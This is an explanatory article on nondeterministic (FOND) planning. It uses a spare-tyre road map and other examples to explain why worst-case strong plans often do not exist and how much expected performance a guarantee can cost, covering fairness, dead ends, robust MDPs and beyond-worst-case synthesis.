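# When worst-case safe policies do not exist or underperform, and what that costs an agent in competition

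## Weak, strong and strong-cyclic plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner, usually a computer program, takes a description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and works out what an agent (a robot, a piece of software or a person) should do to reach the goal. In the oldest form of the problem, every action has exactly one result, so a plan is just a list of actions. Real actions can have several results. A gripper may drop an object or a network request may time out, so whoever sets the problem has to decide how much bad luck a plan must withstand.

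One approach is to require a plan with a worst-case guarantee, meaning that it succeeds under every outcome the model allows, however improbable. Researchers in planning, program verification and machine learning have built tools that look for such plans. Often, though, none exists, and one that does may take longer, use more resources or be more timid than a plan that accepts a small risk. These drawbacks put an agent at a disadvantage when it competes with less careful agents.

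### A road map with spare tyres

A state describes everything the model includes about the situation at one moment. A nondeterministic action has a set of possible outcomes, with no probabilities assigned to them. The right next action depends on earlier outcomes, so a fixed list of actions is not enough. The agent instead needs a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each state it may reach. This setting is called fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning because the agent can always see which state it is in.

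A driver wants to get from A to D in a car with no spare tyre and no room to carry one. The short road runs from A through B and C to D, and neither B nor C has a spare. The long road runs from A through E, F and G to D, and each of those three stops has a spare. Both roads are one-way. The car may get a flat on any drive from one place to the next. It still arrives, but it cannot leave until the driver fits a spare found there. A flat on arrival at D does no harm because the trip is over. A state here records where the car is, whether its tyres are sound and which places still have a spare. The map is a simplified variant of the "triangle tireworld", a standard test problem that *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck) uses as its running example. The problem is hard for planners because the direct road looks attractive.

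*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) gave the definitions that the field still uses for three kinds of plan for such problems. A weak plan reaches the goal under at least one combination of outcomes. A strong plan reaches the goal in a bounded number of steps under every combination. A strong-cyclic plan works by trial and error and may loop, but the goal remains reachable from every state the plan can lead to.

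The short road is a weak plan and nothing more. It works if the tyres survive the drives to B and to C.

### When changing a tyre always works

Suppose first that a driver who has a spare can always fit it. Then the long road gives a strong plan, which is to drive on when the tyres are sound and change any flat. However the tyres behave, the trip takes at most four drives and three changes, or seven actions in total.

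A planner can find this out by working backwards from the goal. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) sets out the classic procedure. It starts with T₀, the set of goal states, and forms Tᵢ₊₁ by adding to Tᵢ every state in which some available action has *all* its outcomes in Tᵢ, repeating until the set stops growing. On the map, T₀ contains the states in which the car is at D. G with sound tyres joins in round one, because the drive from G ends at D either way. G with a flat joins in round two, because changing the tyre leads to G with sound tyres. F with sound tyres joins in round three, because both outcomes of the drive to G are now in the set. F with a flat, E with sound tyres and E with a flat join in rounds four, five and six, and A joins in round seven. The round in which a state joins is the largest number of actions the driver can need from there. B never joins, because one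 outcome of the drive to C is a flat at C, where the driver can do nothing.

The same procedure finds the states from which a weak plan exists if "all its outcomes" is replaced with "at least one of its outcomes". It now adds A in round three, by way of the short road. Many fast planners first look for any sequence of lucky outcomes that reaches the goal and check the unlucky branches afterwards, so they tend to find the short road first. Geffner and Geffner (2018), in *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*, call such a plan misleading because it is shorter than the luckiest run of any policy that solves the problem and does not extend to a full solution. They show that a small change to the tireworld makes the number of misleading plans grow exponentially with the length of the short road.

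### When a change can fail

Suppose now that the wheel nut sometimes sticks and the driver has to try again. The action "change the tyre" then has two outcomes, a sound tyre or the same flat, and the backward procedure stops almost immediately. It cannot add G with a flat to the set, because changing the tyre there may leave it flat. It therefore cannot add F or any earlier state, so no strong plan exists.

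The policy "drive on if the tyres are sound, otherwise change" is still the sensible one, and it is now a strong-cyclic plan. Wherever it takes the driver, some continuation leads to D, but it no longer guarantees arrival within seven actions, or within any fixed number. Helmert and Nebel explain in their lecture slides, *AI Planning*, that a strong plan never visits a state twice, so it cannot run for longer than there are states. A strong plan is the wrong thing to ask for in some tasks because none exists, and they give two examples. Someone hitting a coconut may have to hit it again because nothing happened, and someone building a house of cards may have to start over because it fell down.

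### The fairness assumption

Concluding that the persistent driver arrives requires one more assumption, called fairness. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) adopts the version in which, if an agent applies an action infinitely often in the same state, each of its possible outcomes occurs infinitely often. Informally, an outcome that is possible every time will eventually occur. An endless series of failed tyre changes violates this assumption, so a strong-cyclic plan does not have to handle one. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) still describes fairness as the standard assumption for strong-cyclic solutions.

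The assumption can be understood in terms of chance. If each attempt on the nut works half the time, independently of the others, ten failures in a row happen about once in a thousand trips, and the probability of failing forever is zero. That probability would still be zero if each attempt worked one time in a million, though the wait would be much longer. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) show in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* that when the goal is simply to reach some state, a policy succeeds on every fair run exactly when it succeeds with probability one. Whether it does so depends on which outcomes are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

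For more elaborate goals, treating outcomes as fair and treating them as random can give different results. Aminof and colleagues use a model with a left, a middle and a right state, in which the only action leads from the middle to either side and from either side back to the middle. A run that alternates between left and right forever is fair, since both outcomes keep recurring. But it never goes left twice in a row, which a run of coin flips would sooner or later do. Fairness is therefore a weaker assumption than randomness, though the difference doesn't matter for a driver who only wants to reach D.

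How safe the assumption is depends on what determines the outcomes. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes a strong plan as a winning strategy against an adversary and a strong-cyclic plan as a winning strategy against nature. An adversary who picks the outcomes can make the nut hold on every attempt, and then the driver stays at G until the food runs out.

Retrying can also fail without an adversary. A nut that has rusted solid gives the same result on the fiftieth attempt as on the first, because the attempts share a cause and so are not independent. The model is at fault here because it treats a stiff nut and a seized one as the same state. Retrying is a good policy for the stiff nut and useless for the seized one, and the driver can only tell which it is by failing for a long time.

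Assuming fairness can also make a foolish plan count as a solution. Camacho and McIlraith, in *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption*, describe a robot that must move block A from the top of block B to the table. When the robot tries to pick up a block, its gripper may drop it on the table by mistake. One strong-cyclic plan picks A up, puts it back on B and repeats until the gripper drops it. That plan is a solution under fairness, although it succeeds only when the gripper fails. The robot could instead follow a direct strong plan, which is to pick A up and put it on the table.

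Their other illustration is less convincing. They contrast a lift button, which will open the doors if one presses it often enough, with a lottery, in which no number of plays guarantees a given result. But an honest lottery with independent draws would eventually produce any given number with probability one. The lottery has no useful deadline for doing so, and assuming fairness never guarantees one.

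The fairness assumption doesn't have to cover every action. *FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2022) lets the modeller declare which actions are fair, and under what conditions, and lets an adversary choose the outcomes of the rest. On the long road, only changing a tyre has to be fair. The policy never repeats a drive, so a saboteur who chose where every flat occurs could not stop the driver.

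### When a spare is missing

If changing a flat is reliable again but somebody has taken the spare from F, a flat at F ends the trip. The driver is then in a dead end, which Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define as a state from which the best achievable probability of reaching the goal is zero. A flat at B or C was a dead end from the start, but the driver could avoid it by taking the long road. Now both roads run through a place where a flat ends the trip, so dead ends are unavoidable, meaning that every policy that sets out for D risks entering one. Neither a strong plan nor a strong-cyclic plan exists, and persistence does not help, because a driver with a flat at F has nothing to retry.

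Muise and colleagues apply the term "deadend" to any situation without a strong-cyclic plan, so the driver at A is already in a deadend despite having four good tyres and a decent chance of arriving. Kolobov and colleagues' narrower definition distinguishes a trip that may fail from one that has already failed.

Both roads are now weak plans, so the three kinds of plan cannot rank them. Ranking them requires probabilities, and the usual model that includes these is the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, each outcome of an action has a known probability that depends only on the current state and the action, and each action brings a reward or a cost. If every drive has a 10% chance of ending in a flat, the long road succeeds 90% of the time, because it fails only if the flat comes on the drive from E to F. The short road needs sound tyres at both B and C, so it succeeds with probability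 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

The long road is more likely to succeed for any chance *p* strictly between zero and one, not just 10%. Its probability of success is 1 − *p*, compared with (1 − *p*)² for the short road. A driver who maximises the probability of arrival therefore takes the long road. Requiring a guarantee doesn't help the driver choose, because neither road guarantees arrival.

Geffner and Geffner note that the policies that reach the goal of an MDP with probability one are exactly the strong-cyclic plans of the same model with the probabilities deleted and the possible outcomes kept. A strong-cyclic plan therefore guarantees success only with probability one, which is weaker than guaranteeing it in every possible execution.

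Avoiding harm is a different requirement from reaching a goal. Schmalz and Jain study tasks in which a policy only has to stay out of certain fail states for ever, as a self-driving car must never hit a wall. They give each fail state a score of 1 and every other state the score of its best action's worst outcome, so a safe policy exists from any state that scores 0. This guarantee does not depend on fairness, because any failure happens after finitely many steps and an adversary trying to cause one gains nothing by stalling. If the fail states are the flats at B, C and F, and the driver may stay put, then A scores 0 even with the spare at F missing. Staying at A is a safe policy, but the driver never reaches D.

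### Two separate complaints

One reason people may find worst-case guarantees impractical is that the policy they want does not exist. The driver with no spare at F has this problem, and Camacho and McIlraith remark that FOND problems often have no strong solution.

A strong plan can also exist but perform badly. If the spare is back at F and one drive in a thousand ends in a flat, the short road takes three drives and succeeds on 99.8% of trips. The strong plan still uses the long road, which needs four drives on every trip, because a model without probabilities represents a flat on one drive in a thousand the same way as a flat on every other drive. Even if the long road had forty stops with spares instead of three, the strong plan would still use it.

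Fixing one problem can leave the other unsolved. Delivering a spare to F creates a guaranteed plan but does not make it faster, and shortening the long road does not help a driver who might be stuck at F.

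## Why a strong plan often does not exist

The driver who has no spare at F has no strong plan. A planner can prove this with the same backward search that builds a strong plan when one exists.

### How the search ends

As before, the search starts with the set of goal states. Each round adds every state with an action whose outcomes all lie in the set, and records that action for that state. If the set comes to include every possible starting state, the recorded actions form a strong plan. If a round adds no states before then, the search fails. The search must end in one of these two ways because the number of states is finite.

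Jensen and Veloso (2000), in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, call the states that qualify in a round the strong preimage of the set. The strong preimage of a set V is {s : some action i has δ(s, i) ⊆ V}, where δ(s, i) is the set of states that action i can produce in state s. Under this formula, a car stranded with a flat and no spare would wrongly qualify, because an action that the agent cannot take produces no states, and the empty set is a subset of every set. Kissmann and Edelkamp (2008), in *GAMER*, which describes the planner of that name, avoid this by requiring the action to have at least one outcome.

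Suppose that changing a tyre always works but the spare at F is missing. Round one adds C with sound tyres and G with sound tyres, because the next drive from either place ends at D. Round two adds G with a flat, because G has a spare. Round three adds F with sound tyres, because the drive to G leads to one of the two G states. Round four adds nothing:

- F with a flat has no useful action.
- E with sound tyres leads only to F, where the car may arrive with a flat. E with a flat leads only to E with sound tyres.
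- B with sound tyres leads only to C, which has no spare.
- A leads only to B and E, which are both outside the set.

The search stops with A outside the set, so it has failed, and no strong plan from A exists. In any state outside the set, every action has at least one outcome that is also outside, since otherwise the search would have added the state. If a saboteur chooses the outcomes, it can always pick one outside the set. The agent starts outside and stays there, while all the goal states are inside, so it never reaches a goal, whatever policy it follows and however much it remembers. On the map, the saboteur punctures a tyre on the drive from E to F, or on the drive to B if the driver takes the short road.

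Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, describe their version of the procedure as correct and complete, meaning that any plan it returns is strong and that it finds a strong plan whenever one exists. Kissmann and Edelkamp's planner splits every action into two moves of a game, in which the player picks the action and then an opponent picks the outcome.

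Aminof and colleagues also describe a looser search for weak plans. When the spare at F is missing, this search adds A, B and E, from which the driver can reach D but cannot be sure of it. Flats at B, C and F are in neither set, so the driver cannot reach D from there.

### A power plant, a robot and a football team

Jensen and Veloso tested their planner, UMOP, on a model of a power plant with 2²⁴ (about 17 million) states. Four heat exchangers surround a reactor and send steam to four turbines. In a good state, at least one exchanger and one turbine work, the operator has shut off every broken unit, and the reactor's output matches demand. In a failed state, all the exchangers or all the turbines have broken, and the reactor overheats. Every other state is bad, and the task is to get from any bad state to a good one.

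The operator can work all the controls at once, so one step would be enough if nothing broke in the meantime. But the model's "environment", meaning everything the operator does not control, can break any number of units at any time, and broken units stay broken. All four turbines may break during that step whatever the operator does, so the backward search adds no bad state and no strong plan exists. No strong-cyclic plan exists either, because nothing leads out of a failed state.

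Jensen and Veloso's answer is "optimistic planning", which requires only one good outcome per action but still produces a policy for every state it covers. UMOP found such a policy in 0.92 seconds on a 450 MHz PC. In one bad state, two exchangers are broken and the reactor produces one unit of energy when demand is two. The policy shuts off both exchangers and raises output to two, as a competent operator would.

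Jensen and Veloso call this policy optimal because it takes the shortest way to a good state and no other policy avoids the danger. That argument works for the plant because the environment can break the same units whatever the operator does. It fails when some actions are riskier than others. On the road map, optimistic planning chooses the short road, although the long road gives a better chance of arrival even with the spare at F missing. It still chooses the short road when every spare is in place and the long road is certain to succeed. Jensen and Veloso accept that their method can miss a strong plan, and they recommend the method where no guarantee is available or where the shortest plan matters.

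They also use an older example in which a robot has to lift a block from position 0 to position 3, one position at a time. A baby hits the robot at every step, and any hit may break it permanently. The search adds the state where the block is at position 2 and the robot works, because the last lift succeeds even if the baby breaks the robot during it. It cannot add position 1, because the robot may break on the way to position 2. A guarantee therefore exists only when one lift remains. The optimistic policy is to keep lifting while the robot works. If each hit had a 10% chance of breaking the robot, this policy would succeed 81% of the time, since only the first two hits matter.

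Jensen and Veloso's football example has strong plans for some starting positions and none for others. Two teams move on a grid of 64 squares, and the planner controls the team with the ball. To score, it has to get a player with the ball in front of the opposing goal while no opponent is in the goal area. If an opponent is already there, no strong plan exists. They therefore ran the search until it found no new positions, which gave them every position from which the attackers can score whatever the defenders do. In one five-a-side position, the attackers need two steps. A failed search can still be useful because it shows which situations the agent should try to reach and gives a guaranteed plan from each.

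### The problems of the 2008 planning competition

The 2008 International Planning Competition, a contest in which planning programs attempt a common set of problems, had a track for fully observable nondeterministic problems. *6th International Planning Competition* (Bryce and Buffet, 2008), written by the organisers, sets out the rules. A valid policy had to specify an action for every non-goal state it could reach, and the goal had to remain reachable from each of those states. Strong-cyclic plans meet both conditions. If a problem had a plan without loops, the organisers would score a plan by its longest possible run. Otherwise, they would score it only by the time the planner took to find it.

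The provision for loop-free plans was of little use. Calderon Jaramillo, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Fast Strong Planning for FOND Problems with Multi-Root Directed Acyclic Graphs*, found that no problem in the 2008 competition had a strong solution. To test the planner they had written for strong plans, they altered four of the competition's domains (families of problems that share the same actions).

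| Domain | Original task or difficulty | What Calderon Jaramillo and colleagues changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tireworld | An attempt to change a tyre can fail and leave the flat in place. | Changing a tyre always works. |
| First-responders | Unloading a fire unit may not put the fire out, and treating a victim on the scene may do nothing. | Unloading always puts the fire out. Treatment either heals the victim or leaves the victim dying, and a vehicle must then take the victim to hospital. |
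| Faults | The agent has to complete a set of operations, and faults can occur. | An operation can finish despite a fault, and the limit on faults equals the number of operations. |
| Blocksworld | The gripper may drop a block on the table. | Picking up a block can cause a fault that needs a repair, and the goal is always to have every block on the table. |

In the altered tireworld, changing a tire always works, whereas before a wheel nut could stick. The other changes show that a guarantee does not require more reliable actions. In the original first-responders domain, treatment can do nothing, so the crew may have to try again forever. In the altered domain, treatment can instead leave the victim dying. This outcome is worse, but it helps to create strong plans because the plan can continue with the trip to hospital. A strong plan has to finish in a bounded number of steps, however much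 harm occurs on the way. In the altered blocksworld, a dropped block lands where the goal requires it to be. When the goal is a tower, a drop undoes work, and this can happen again and again.

The finding is weak evidence about how often strong plans exist in practice, because it comes from one competition with a handful of domains, whose designers wanted interesting problems for planners that handle loops. The International Planning Competition's *Results* (2008) list only one finalist in the track, Kissmann and Edelkamp's Gamer, which won. Even strong-cyclic plans were not always available. Kissmann and Edelkamp tried Gamer on the tireworld example that the organisers had published and found only a weak plan, so under the rules Gamer had to report "no solution". A missing spare on every route would have that effect, even if tyre changes were reliable.

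### What usually rules out a guarantee

No strong plan exists if the agent must rely on an action that may change nothing. This is the mildest cause, because when the outcomes are fair, the agent can repeat the action until it works.

Irreversible failures, such as the broken robot and the flat at F, are more serious because trying again does not help. A strong plan can still exist if the agent can avoid the risk, as the driver can avoid B by taking the long road when F has a spare. No strong plan exists when every policy that might succeed has to run the risk.

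A limit on actions can turn a slow success into an irreversible failure. If every spare is in place and tire changes always work, the driver on the long road needs at most seven actions. If the driver must arrive within six, each state has to include the number of actions left. Flats at E, F and G then use up all six before the last drive. The short road needs only three actions but may strand the car, so no strong plan exists. A deadline also rules out strong-cyclic plans for a driver with a sticking nut, since repeated failures can lead to a state with no time left. The fairness assumption does not help, because it guarantees only eventual success, which may come after the deadline.

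Running out of a resource works the same way. Each stop on the long road has one spare, which is enough because the driver passes each stop once. The power plant has eight units that can break and no action that repairs them, so the number of working units can only fall.

Opponents are another reason a strong plan may not exist, since a defender who stands in the goal area does so on purpose. The backward search, however, treats the defender and the tyre alike. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) proves that a strong plan is a policy that reaches the goal when every action is adversarial, meaning that its outcomes need not be fair. A failed search therefore shows that an adversary who controlled every outcome could stop the agent, but not whether such an adversary exists. If only chance can stop a driver, the driver may have no strong plan and still arrive 90%,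 or even 99.9999%, of the time.

### How hard it is to show that no plan exists

A backward search can stop as soon as it covers the starting states, but if no strong plan exists, it has to continue until no more states qualify. The number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact added to the model. Gamer and MBP, an older planner by Cimatti and colleagues, store sets of states in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram, which can still become very large.

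Calderon Jaramillo and colleagues tested planners on 30 blocksworld problems that have strong-cyclic plans but no strong ones. Given 20 minutes per problem, Gamer and MBP each proved that no strong plan exists for 10 problems, and the new planner did so for 29.

The planner works forward from the start and crosses out actions that no strong plan could use. With the sticking wheel nut, "change the tyre" can lead back to the state in which the driver took it, so the planner crosses it out. A flat at G is then a dead end with no actions left, so the planner also crosses out the drive from F to G, which might lead there. The same reasoning removes the drives from E to F and from A to E. It also removes the short road, which can end in a flat at B. A then has no actions left, which proves that no strong plan exists. The planner has five such rules. With only one rule switched on at a time, it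 settled between 10 and 14 of the 30 problems, so the gain came from combining them. The paper suggests using a quick negative answer as a signal to start looking for a strong-cyclic plan.

Researchers have more recently asked the corresponding question about safety, which is whether any policy is certain to avoid a set of fail states from a given state. Schmalz and Jain study this question because engineers increasingly train neural networks to choose actions, and such networks come with no guarantee. If a trained policy crashes, a tester needs to know whether another policy would certainly have avoided the crash. Schmalz and Jain call a state unsafe if no policy is certain to avoid failure from there, and they call a choice made in a safe state a "fault" if it may lead to an unsafe state.

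Suppose that, on the map with no spare at F, the fail states are flats at B, C and F, and the driver can always choose to stay put. Driving from A to E is not a fault, because E has a spare and the driver can stop there. Driving from E to F and driving from A to B are both faults, and every policy that can reach D includes one of them. If a tester treated each fault as a defect and removed it, the driver would never reach D.

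One way to find the unsafe states mirrors the search for strong plans. It starts with the set of fail states and repeatedly adds any state where *every* available action has at least one outcome in the set. Its running time is proportional to the number of transitions in the model. But Schmalz and Jain's problems have exponentially many fail states, and the program runs out of memory while listing them. Binary decision diagrams can hold the initial list, but they grow too large after a few rounds.

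An earlier program, TarjanSafe, searches forward from the state in question for a safe policy. It is usually fast, but it may re-examine a state for every path that leads there. Schmalz and Jain construct a family of problems in which the number of paths doubles with each layer of states. With 40 layers, the problem has only 82 states but about a trillion paths.

Their own program, iPI, follows a preferred action in each state and switches to another if that one may lead to a state already marked unsafe. If a state has no acceptable action left, the program marks it unsafe too. It repeats the pass until it meets no unsafe state, and so has found a safe policy, or until it marks the starting state unsafe. It has to repeat the pass because, in a model with loops, it may rely on a state early on and only later discover that the state is unsafe. In the worst case, the running time grows with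 the product of the number of states, the number of actions and the largest number of outcomes per action, which is far slower than exponential growth.

On existing test problems, including block stacking, package transport and a simulated car following another, iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally well. The iPI variants solved almost every problem within a second, though some had up to 80 integer variables. Schmalz and Jain then added a problem based on the game *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird has to circulate among obstacles for ever. TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's when the starting state was safe, but the two were about equal when it was unsafe. Loops rule out a strong plan, but they help here because a policy that loops for ever without touching an obstacle completely solves a safety problem.

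### The answer depends on the model

All these programs decide whether a guarantee exists in a model, and the answer depends on which outcomes a person chose to include. Suppose the modeller adds one more outcome to every action, "the power fails and stays off". No action taken outside the goal now leads only to goal states, so the backward search stops in its first round. Every strong and strong-cyclic plan disappears. If the power always comes back and the outage changes nothing else, the strong-cyclic plans survive but the strong ones do not. Almost any machine can lose power, so a modeller who listed every conceivable outcome would find a guarantee only for goals already achieved.

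Deleting outcomes from the model can restore a strong plan. If the modeller decides that the drive from E to F cannot cause a flat, the driver with no spare at F has a strong plan again, with at most six actions (four drives and two changes). The road is unchanged, so if that drive really causes a flat one time in ten, the driver still arrives on 90% of trips. The plan guarantees arrival only if no flat occurs on that drive. Jensen and Veloso's football plans have a similar condition. They work whatever the modelled defenders do, but those defenders have no action for handling the ball, so they can never intercept a pass.

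The test for a strong plan does not use probabilities, which would show which outcomes a modeller can reasonably leave out. Whether a flat tire happens on half of all drives or on one in a trillion, no strong plan exists unless the modeller removes the flat from the model. Yet a driver who faced the one-in-a-trillion risk could make the trip every day for a million years and almost certainly never be stranded.

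A modeller can try to make a strong plan possible by ignoring outcomes below some probability threshold, but small risks add up over a long plan. Suppose the threshold is one in 900 and a plan has a thousand actions, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The plan counts as strong because the model leaves out every disaster, but the chance of getting through all thousand actions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be useful, a threshold has to apply to the plan as a whole, which requires a model with probabilities.

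A modeller can also assume a limit on the total number of breakages. Suppose that at most three of the power plant's eight units ever break. At least one exchanger and one turbine always survive, so the plant never reaches a failed state. Each new breakage can spoil only one attempt to restore a good state, so the operator succeeds within four steps. The operator's plan is therefore strong, and it consists of the same control actions that the optimistic planner chose without any guarantee. The new guarantee holds only if no more than three units break, and a single flood in the turbine hall could break more.

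## How a guarantee lowers performance when it can be had

With every spare in place, the driver on the road map has a strong plan, the long road, but may still have reason to prefer the short one. Suppose reaching D is worth 100 to the driver by the short road and 95 by the long road, because the trip takes longer, and never arriving is worth 0. If one drive in a thousand ends in a flat, the short road is worth 99.8 on average, so a driver who insists on certain arrival gives up 4.8.

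That difference is the price of the guarantee. Let Π be the set of all policies, let Π_G be the set of policies that satisfy a guarantee G, and let E(π) be the expected value of policy π, meaning its average result over many runs. Then:

price(G) = max {E(π) : π ∈ Π} − max {E(π) : π ∈ Π_G}

When the aim is to minimize a quantity such as travel time, the performance loss from a guarantee is the lowest expected value with the guarantee minus the lowest without it. The loss is never negative, because every policy in Π_G is also in Π. It can be zero, as when one drive in ten ends in a flat. The short road is then worth only 81, and the driver would take the long road even without the guarantee. A stricter guarantee leaves fewer policies in Π_G, so it can increase the loss but never reduce it.

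The formula is undefined when Π_G is empty, as it is for guaranteed arrival when the spare at F is missing. The driver can then choose a weaker guarantee, such as never being stranded, which staying at A satisfies. But staying at A is worth nothing, so the driver loses the whole value of the trip. If one drive in a thousand ends in a flat, the driver gives up an expected value of 99.8 to avoid a failure that would happen in about two of a thousand trips.

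### A commuter with a meeting

The loss also depends on which safe policy the agent uses. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) describes a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes but also wants a short trip on average. The car takes 33 minutes on average, but can take more than 60 in heavy traffic. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The commuter can also try the train and, if it is late three times in a row, go home and cycle. That policy never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.45.

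Cycling every day therefore takes 12 minutes longer than driving, while the train policy takes about 4.5 minutes longer. The guarantee itself adds at most 4.5 minutes, because the formula compares the car with the best policy that meets the guarantee. A commuter who always cycles loses the other 7.5 minutes by choosing a safe policy that is slower than the train.

The train policy works because a commuter who meets too many delays can give up on the train while there is still time to cycle. With a limit of exactly 45 minutes, the commuter has to cycle from the start, and the average time lost to the guarantee rises to 12 minutes. Below 45 minutes, no policy can guarantee arrival within the limit, because the car may hit heavy traffic and the train may be repeatedly late.

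The commuter should act differently at the station after one delay than after three. A policy based only on location cannot make that distinction, so the state also has to include the number of delays so far, just as the driver's state had to include the number of actions left when there was a deadline.

Bruyère and colleagues call the general task the "beyond worst-case synthesis problem". The user supplies a game that lists every move the environment could make, a probabilistic model of how the environment normally behaves, a worst-case limit and a target for the average. The model may give zero probability to moves that only an opponent would make. The algorithm decides whether some policy with finite memory respects the limit against every possible move and also meets the target under the probabilistic model, and constructs such a policy if one exists. An error in the probabilities can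 make the policy miss the target but cannot break the guarantee, which depends only on the list of possible moves.

How much harder it is to combine a worst-case guarantee with a good average than to pursue either alone depends on what the agent is trying to optimise. For trips like the commuter's, a computer can find the best worst-case policy or the best average policy in polynomial time, so the work grows modestly with the size of the problem. Combining the two is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. The method of Bruyère and colleagues takes time that grows with the numbers themselves, so stating the limit as 3,600 seconds instead of 60 minutes can greatly increase the work. For systems that run forever and aim for a high average reward per step, the combined problem is in the same complexity class as the worst-case problem alone, although the policy may need much more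 memory.

Bruyère and colleagues describe their policies as strongly risk averse because they exclude any outcome beyond the limit, however improbable.

### How the price rises with the promise

*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that cannot see everything about their situation. In one example, a robot must mine ore that could be either of two types, one of which has a 90% chance of being present. The robot can mine at once in the mode for the likelier type, but if it guesses wrong, it can no longer mine the ore. It can use a safe mode, which works 60% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. Or it can spend one step using a sensor that identifies the ore, after which the right mode always works. The reward is 50 for ore mined on the first step and halves with every further step.

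| Payment guaranteed on every run | Best policy | Average payment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Guess the likelier type | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | Try the safe mode up to twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 8 |
| 12 | Try the safe mode once, then use the sensor | 35 | 10 |
| 25 | Use the sensor at once | 25 | 20 |
| More than 25 | None exists | – | – |

Chatterjee and colleagues give the averages of 45, 37 and 25, and the 35 follows from their probabilities. Any guarantee above zero rules out guessing, because a wrong guess yields no reward. The best remaining policy is to try the safe mode many times before turning to the sensor, which yields an average reward of at most 37.5. Requiring even a small guarantee therefore lowers the average by at least 7.5, but raising the guarantee from 5 to 12 lowers it by only 2 more.

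Before the robot starts, the method computes the reward that the robot can guarantee from each situation. During the run, a filter allows an action only if its worst immediate reward, plus the discounted reward that the robot can guarantee afterwards, covers the part of the guarantee not yet met. An ordinary planner then picks the allowed action with the best average reward. With a guarantee of 12, the filter allows the safe mode at first, because after a failure the robot could still use the sensor, which would then yield 12.5. After one failure, the filter allows only the sensor.

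### Losses that the requirement does not explain

A cautious policy can lose more performance than its guarantee requires. Conservatism, the performance lost by guarding against rare or impossible outcomes, has three main sources. The requirement itself may forbid a gamble that nearly always succeeds. The uncertainty set, a range of possible models, may be wider than it needs to be. The method of analysis may underestimate what a policy can guarantee. Only the loss due to the requirement is necessary for safety. Better data can narrow the uncertainty set and better computation can sharpen the analysis, which improves performance without weakening the guarantee.

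An MDP needs a probability for each outcome, and somebody has to estimate it. A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set U of possible probabilities and looks for the policy with the best expected value under the least favourable member of U. This policy attains max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P), where R(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π when the probabilities are P. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the theory. An earlier paper with the same title (2010) shows one way to build such a set, using past observations to find a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. It then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region.

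The driver can do the same. After 100 drives without a flat, the driver can rule out, with 95% confidence, a flat rate above about 3%. At 3% the short road is worth about 94, so the robust choice is the long road at 95. After 200 drives without a flat, the limit falls to about 1.5%. The short road is then worth at least 97, and the driver switches to it without being any less careful. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the wider range of possible rates was lowering the driver's average result by 4.8 per trip, and records from another hundred drives removed that loss. But the driver cannot know that the caution is unnecessary until those records exist.

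A robust MDP's guarantee is also weaker than a worst-case guarantee. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that it protects against uncertainty about the probabilities but ignores how outcomes vary by chance from run to run. The driver who switches to the short road has a guarantee about the average over many trips and may still be stranded on any one of them. Rigter also criticises the approach for sacrificing performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a highly unlikely one.

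Choosing a fast algorithm can also widen the uncertainty set. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state with probability *p* and otherwise to a bad one, while another action leads to the good state with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is unknown, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the actions still reaches the good state half the time. But efficient algorithms for robust MDPs usually assume rectangularity, which in its strictest form gives every state and action its own independent range of transition probabilities. The set then includes a case in which both actions always lead to the bad state, so the agent can guarantee nothing, even though this case is impossible when the two probabilities add up to one. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an algorithm that can work with non-rectangular sets, but its performance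 bound gets worse the further a set is from a rectangular one.

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, measure how much guarding against a whole set of possible costs raises expected cost. In their example, the owner of a machine decides at each stage whether to replace it at a known cost or keep running it and risk further wear. The owner knows the running costs only within ranges, which widen as the machine wears out. The policy that is best for the nominal running costs, those in the middle of the ranges, has an expected cost of 16.79 at those costs and 29.28 in the worst case. The policy that is best in the worst case has expected costs of 18.76 and 25.68, respectively. Choosing it therefore raises the expected cost by about 12% at the nominal running costs and lowers it by about 12% in the worst case.

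Whether the guarantee is worth the lost performance depends on how likely the worst case is, which here requires every running cost to reach the top of its range at once. Researchers in linear optimisation relax that assumption by limiting how many quantities can take their worst values together. Xu and Mannor instead compute every efficient compromise between the two policies and let the owner choose.

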